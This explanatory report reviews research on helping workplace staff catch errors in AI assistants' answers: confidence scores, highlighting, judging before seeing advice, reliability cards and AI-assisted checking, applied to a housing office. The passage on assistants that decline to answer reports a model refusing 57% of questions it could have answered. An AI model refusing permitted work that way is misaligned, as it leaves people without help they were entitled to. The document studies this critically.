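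This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and language models tend to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when the same options appeared as a user's.

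Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked a model each training question many times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence.

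After training, one of the models, GPT-4.1-mini, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4 percentage points on school mathematics problems, down from 75. The probability that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53%, barely better than a coin toss, to 76%. The model's answers were no more accurate, but its confidence scores discriminated better between right and wrong answers, an improvement that calibration courses for people have mostly failed to produce.

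However, the model's gains were smaller in subjects it had not trained on, such as medicine and law. Learning to state confidence in one answer also didn't reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. An employer should therefore ask a supplier for results on questions like the employer's own. Even at 76%, the model will give many wrong answers with high confidence.

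Users also have to understand what the AI's stated confidence means. Steyvers and colleagues note that models seem to have internal signals of uncertainty that often don't appear in their answers, which are all that users see. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to.

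The same researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different confidence and source labels, or with no labels. The labels slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

Showing users an AI's stated confidence can make them more overconfident. In an experiment with 1,364 people reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers made participants more confident in their own, and seeing the model's confidence as well seemed to add to this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether its advice was right, though both effects were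 small.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to every answer would therefore work much like a general warning.

Accurate confidence scores are more promising. When Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI, well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes an experiment in which people followed confident advice more often than unconfident advice and still made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score is most useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

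Confidence scores and training complement each other. A ten-minute lesson could explain what "95% sure" means, show that one in twenty such answers is wrong, and let staff practise on examples. Without the lesson, staff may treat 95% as a guarantee.

### Assistants that decline to answer

An assistant can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it declines 150 of the 1,000 questions, 50 of which it would have answered wrongly and 100 correctly. If staff catch 40% of the errors they see, the number they miss falls from 60 to 30. But they also have to work out 100 answers that the assistant would have got right.

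Some models have avoided made-up answers by declining too many questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had the lowest rate of made-up answers but declined 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer. A supplier who advertises a low error rate should also say how many questions the assistant declines.

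Users may not welcome the caution. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI that never declined to answer, did so occasionally, or did so often. People were most satisfied with right answers, then with made-up ones, and least satisfied when the AI declined. They preferred made-up answers to no answer even though they rated them less accurate than the right ones. Explaining why the AI had declined improved satisfaction only when it declined rarely.

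The researchers also found that people did not put more faith in an AI's answers when it sometimes declined to answer. This is a mixed result for an employer, because declining didn't make the AI more credible, but it also didn't make people more likely to believe its remaining errors. Staff who want a quick answer may switch to another chatbot, so a course should explain why the assistant declines some questions and whom to ask instead.

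### Marks on doubtful passages

A single confidence score for a long reply doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the consulting firm Accenture tested coloured highlighting as a solution. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output.

Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes three kinds of marking for AI replies. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, company databases or public information. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, and blue text below the reply listed points from the prompt that the AI had left out. Some participants saw all three kinds, some saw two, and some saw none.

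Two kinds of marking gave the best balance, helping people find more inaccuracies and omissions without taking much longer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' own account, also reports greater accuracy with no significant increase in time. The experiment is valuable because it tested professionals on a realistic task and covered omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent summary.

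Stackpole's article doesn't report how large the improvement was or how many correct passages people changed unnecessarily. The second figure matters because Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Marks can also falsely reassure people. If a tool marks 60 of 100 errors, staff may read the passages containing the other 40 less carefully than they would without the tool.

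Seeing the marks did not make participants in the Accenture experiment more likely to say that they had been accurate. Renée Gosline, who led the research at MIT, takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors.

Links to sources have similar strengths and weaknesses. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked an AI's sources were better at judging when they could rely on it, but still accepted some wrong answers. People often ignore links, though, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. Links would be more useful if people practiced opening a source and finding the relevant sentence.

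Making the evidence behind an AI's answers more visible doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matched each claim in an AI's answers about research papers to its evidence. People trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but this did not change how they edited its text. This may be because learning to use the tool took attention away from the writing.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

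Another change is to hide the AI's answer until users have given their own. A randomised trial published in September 2026 tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group made a choice before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the recommendations matched experts' choices and six were misleading.

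When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had judged first had 1.91 times the other AI group's odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if 40% of the other AI group had chosen correctly, 56% of those who judged first would have. Those who judged first were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation in full (odds ratio 0.40).

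When the recommendation was good, judging first made no reliable difference (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). A group that would have got 80% right might get 77%, with a plausible range of about 71% to 82%. If people had only become warier, they should have lost about as much on good advice as they gained on bad, so the result suggests they became better at telling good advice from bad. The trial used written scenarios, half of them with misleading advice, and doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of mostly good advice.

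Answering before seeing the AI's answer helps less when people have no idea of the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which an AI's answer differed from the person's first answer. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence. Training people in the subject should therefore make this design more effective, by giving them a first answer they have good reason to keep.

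Making people click a button to see the advice is not an adequate substitute for making them commit to an answer, as the trainee teachers had to. Committing to an answer requires more thought than a click. In the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI rarely said "I don't know", whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically.

Housing office staff could enter their own deadline before seeing the assistant's. If the assistant gets 40 of 100 deadlines wrong, the officer gets 10 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 4. The two dates will differ in at least 42 cases, so the officer will know to count those again. But the officer has to work out every deadline, so the assistant provides a second opinion and no longer saves time. That may be worthwhile for eviction dates but not for routine letters. Working out the deadlines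 also keeps officers in practice.

### Reliability cards and contrasting replies

People might need less help from the interface if they knew how good the assistant was at each task. Welsch (2026), in *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, tested two ways to show them, in a study of 917 people working on 12 planning and organising problems. A card showed how reliable the assistant was at the current task, and contrasting replies let users compare answers. Other participants had pauses during the work, a chance to reflect after each problem, or an ordinary assistant.

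The cards and the contrasting replies made people less overconfident and better at estimating performance. Across all the problems taken together, people's confidence also better predicted which answers were right. But they didn't solve the problems better, and the experiment did not establish that they got better at telling right from wrong answers to the same problem.

Both findings about confidence can be true at the same time. Suppose 90% of people solve an easy problem and 30% solve a hard one. If everyone learns to be 90% sure on the easy problem and 30% sure on the hard one, confidence will track accuracy much better overall, but nobody who attempted the hard problem will know whether they are among the 30% who solved it. A reliability card could still help housing office staff by showing that they should check deadlines before routine answers, but they would need another way to find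 the wrong deadlines.

Feedback on people's own use of AI had a similar limit. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which such feedback led participants to hand less of their work to the assistant. But it did not make their predictions of their test scores more accurate, or their confidence a better guide to which answers they had got right.

Arguments on both sides may do more to help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation with showing the AI's answer alone. Only explanations that gave points for and against the answer led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. One-sided explanations and the model's written reasoning did not do both, although people who saw them accepted about three-quarters of right answers.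 In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, however, arguments for both answers did not raise overall accuracy.

### AI help with checking AI answers

As AI answers get longer and harder to check, people may want another AI to help check them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 people and 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, deception by AI models and whether an AI agent's planned actions were safe. Illingworth credits the study to Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, but Sampura Research led it, and each of those institutions had one co-author.

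People answered either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Each result is the most common answer among three people. We calculated the false alarm rates and d-prime from the published figures, counting a wrong answer as a false alarm if the model had got the question right.

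| | Alone, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's possible answers | Alone, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's smaller parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions: right** | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| **Model wrong: people right** | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| **Model right: people wrong** | 24% | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| **D-prime** | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Overall accuracy barely changed because a large loss and a large gain nearly cancelled out. With Sonnet's help, people lost 16 points on the 35% of questions that Sonnet got wrong and gained 7 points on the 65% it got right. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose slightly. In both cases, people's answers moved closer to the model's.

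The d-prime values suggest that people who saw Sonnet's possible answers became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while Gemini's help seems mainly to have made people follow Gemini more often. These values are rough because some questions had more than two possible answers, so a person could reject a model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

The researchers call these comparisons observational, so they don't establish that the assistance caused the drop. Because they tested each method with only one model, the results don't separate the method's effect from the model's. They also chose tasks on which models often fail, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to everyday use.

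The details still suggest why the help failed. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. On unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

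On 12.7% of the questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always picking the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, but it is hard to know which answer to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

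One suggestion is to show people evidence without the AI's conclusion. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. In the housing office, the tool would show the notice clause and a calendar, and the officer would work out the date.

### Choosing a remedy and paying for it

Each remedy suits a different kind of error. These examples apply the evidence to the housing office, but no trial has directly compared the three remedies.

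| Kind of error | Example | Best first remedy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check, but varied** | A letter misquotes the tenant's complaint | Training | The employer, in staff time |
| **Common, with a clear pattern** | A miscounted deadline | A change to the AI | The supplier or employer, mostly once |
| **Hard to see and very harmful** | An eviction notice on the wrong legal ground | An independent check | The employer, in a second person's time |

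Training suits errors that staff can catch by checking something they already have, such as the tenant's letter. The AI's developer can't foresee every case and may not have the information that shows the answer is wrong. Training has to be repeated, because new employees need the course and everyone needs refreshers. At three hours each, 200 employees would spend 600 hours a year on it.

Training time is poorly spent on a common error with a clear pattern. If a date calculator can prevent most deadline errors, installing one is better than teaching 200 people to manage without it. A large employer may be able to add such a tool itself, but only the developer can retrain the model to state its confidence properly, and it may then raise its price. If the developer instead makes the assistant decline more questions, much of the work returns to the staff who have to answer them.

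An independent check is necessary when an error would do serious harm and a trained user would probably miss it. The person checking should work out the answer without seeing the assistant's. If 20 of 1,000 answers could lead to an eviction and a second officer spends 15 minutes checking each of them, the work takes five hours. Accenture uses a similar filter for its own AI projects. Stackpole reports that project owners answer four questions about risk, and riskier projects get extra oversight.

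A second AI would be cheaper than a second officer, but more likely to make the same mistakes as the first AI. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A second AI could reasonably screen routine answers, while a person checks the eviction notices.

Employers can also avoid paying by making each user responsible for catching the AI's errors. Irons, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that well-publicised cases of misconduct by lawyers using AI led to such policies. A policy like this is easy to write, but it doesn't give anyone the time or knowledge to find the errors. An employer that adopts one should at least set aside time for checking and reduce the number of cases each person handles. Otherwise staff will have to choose between missing their targets and sending out unchecked answers,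 and tenants will be harmed by the errors.
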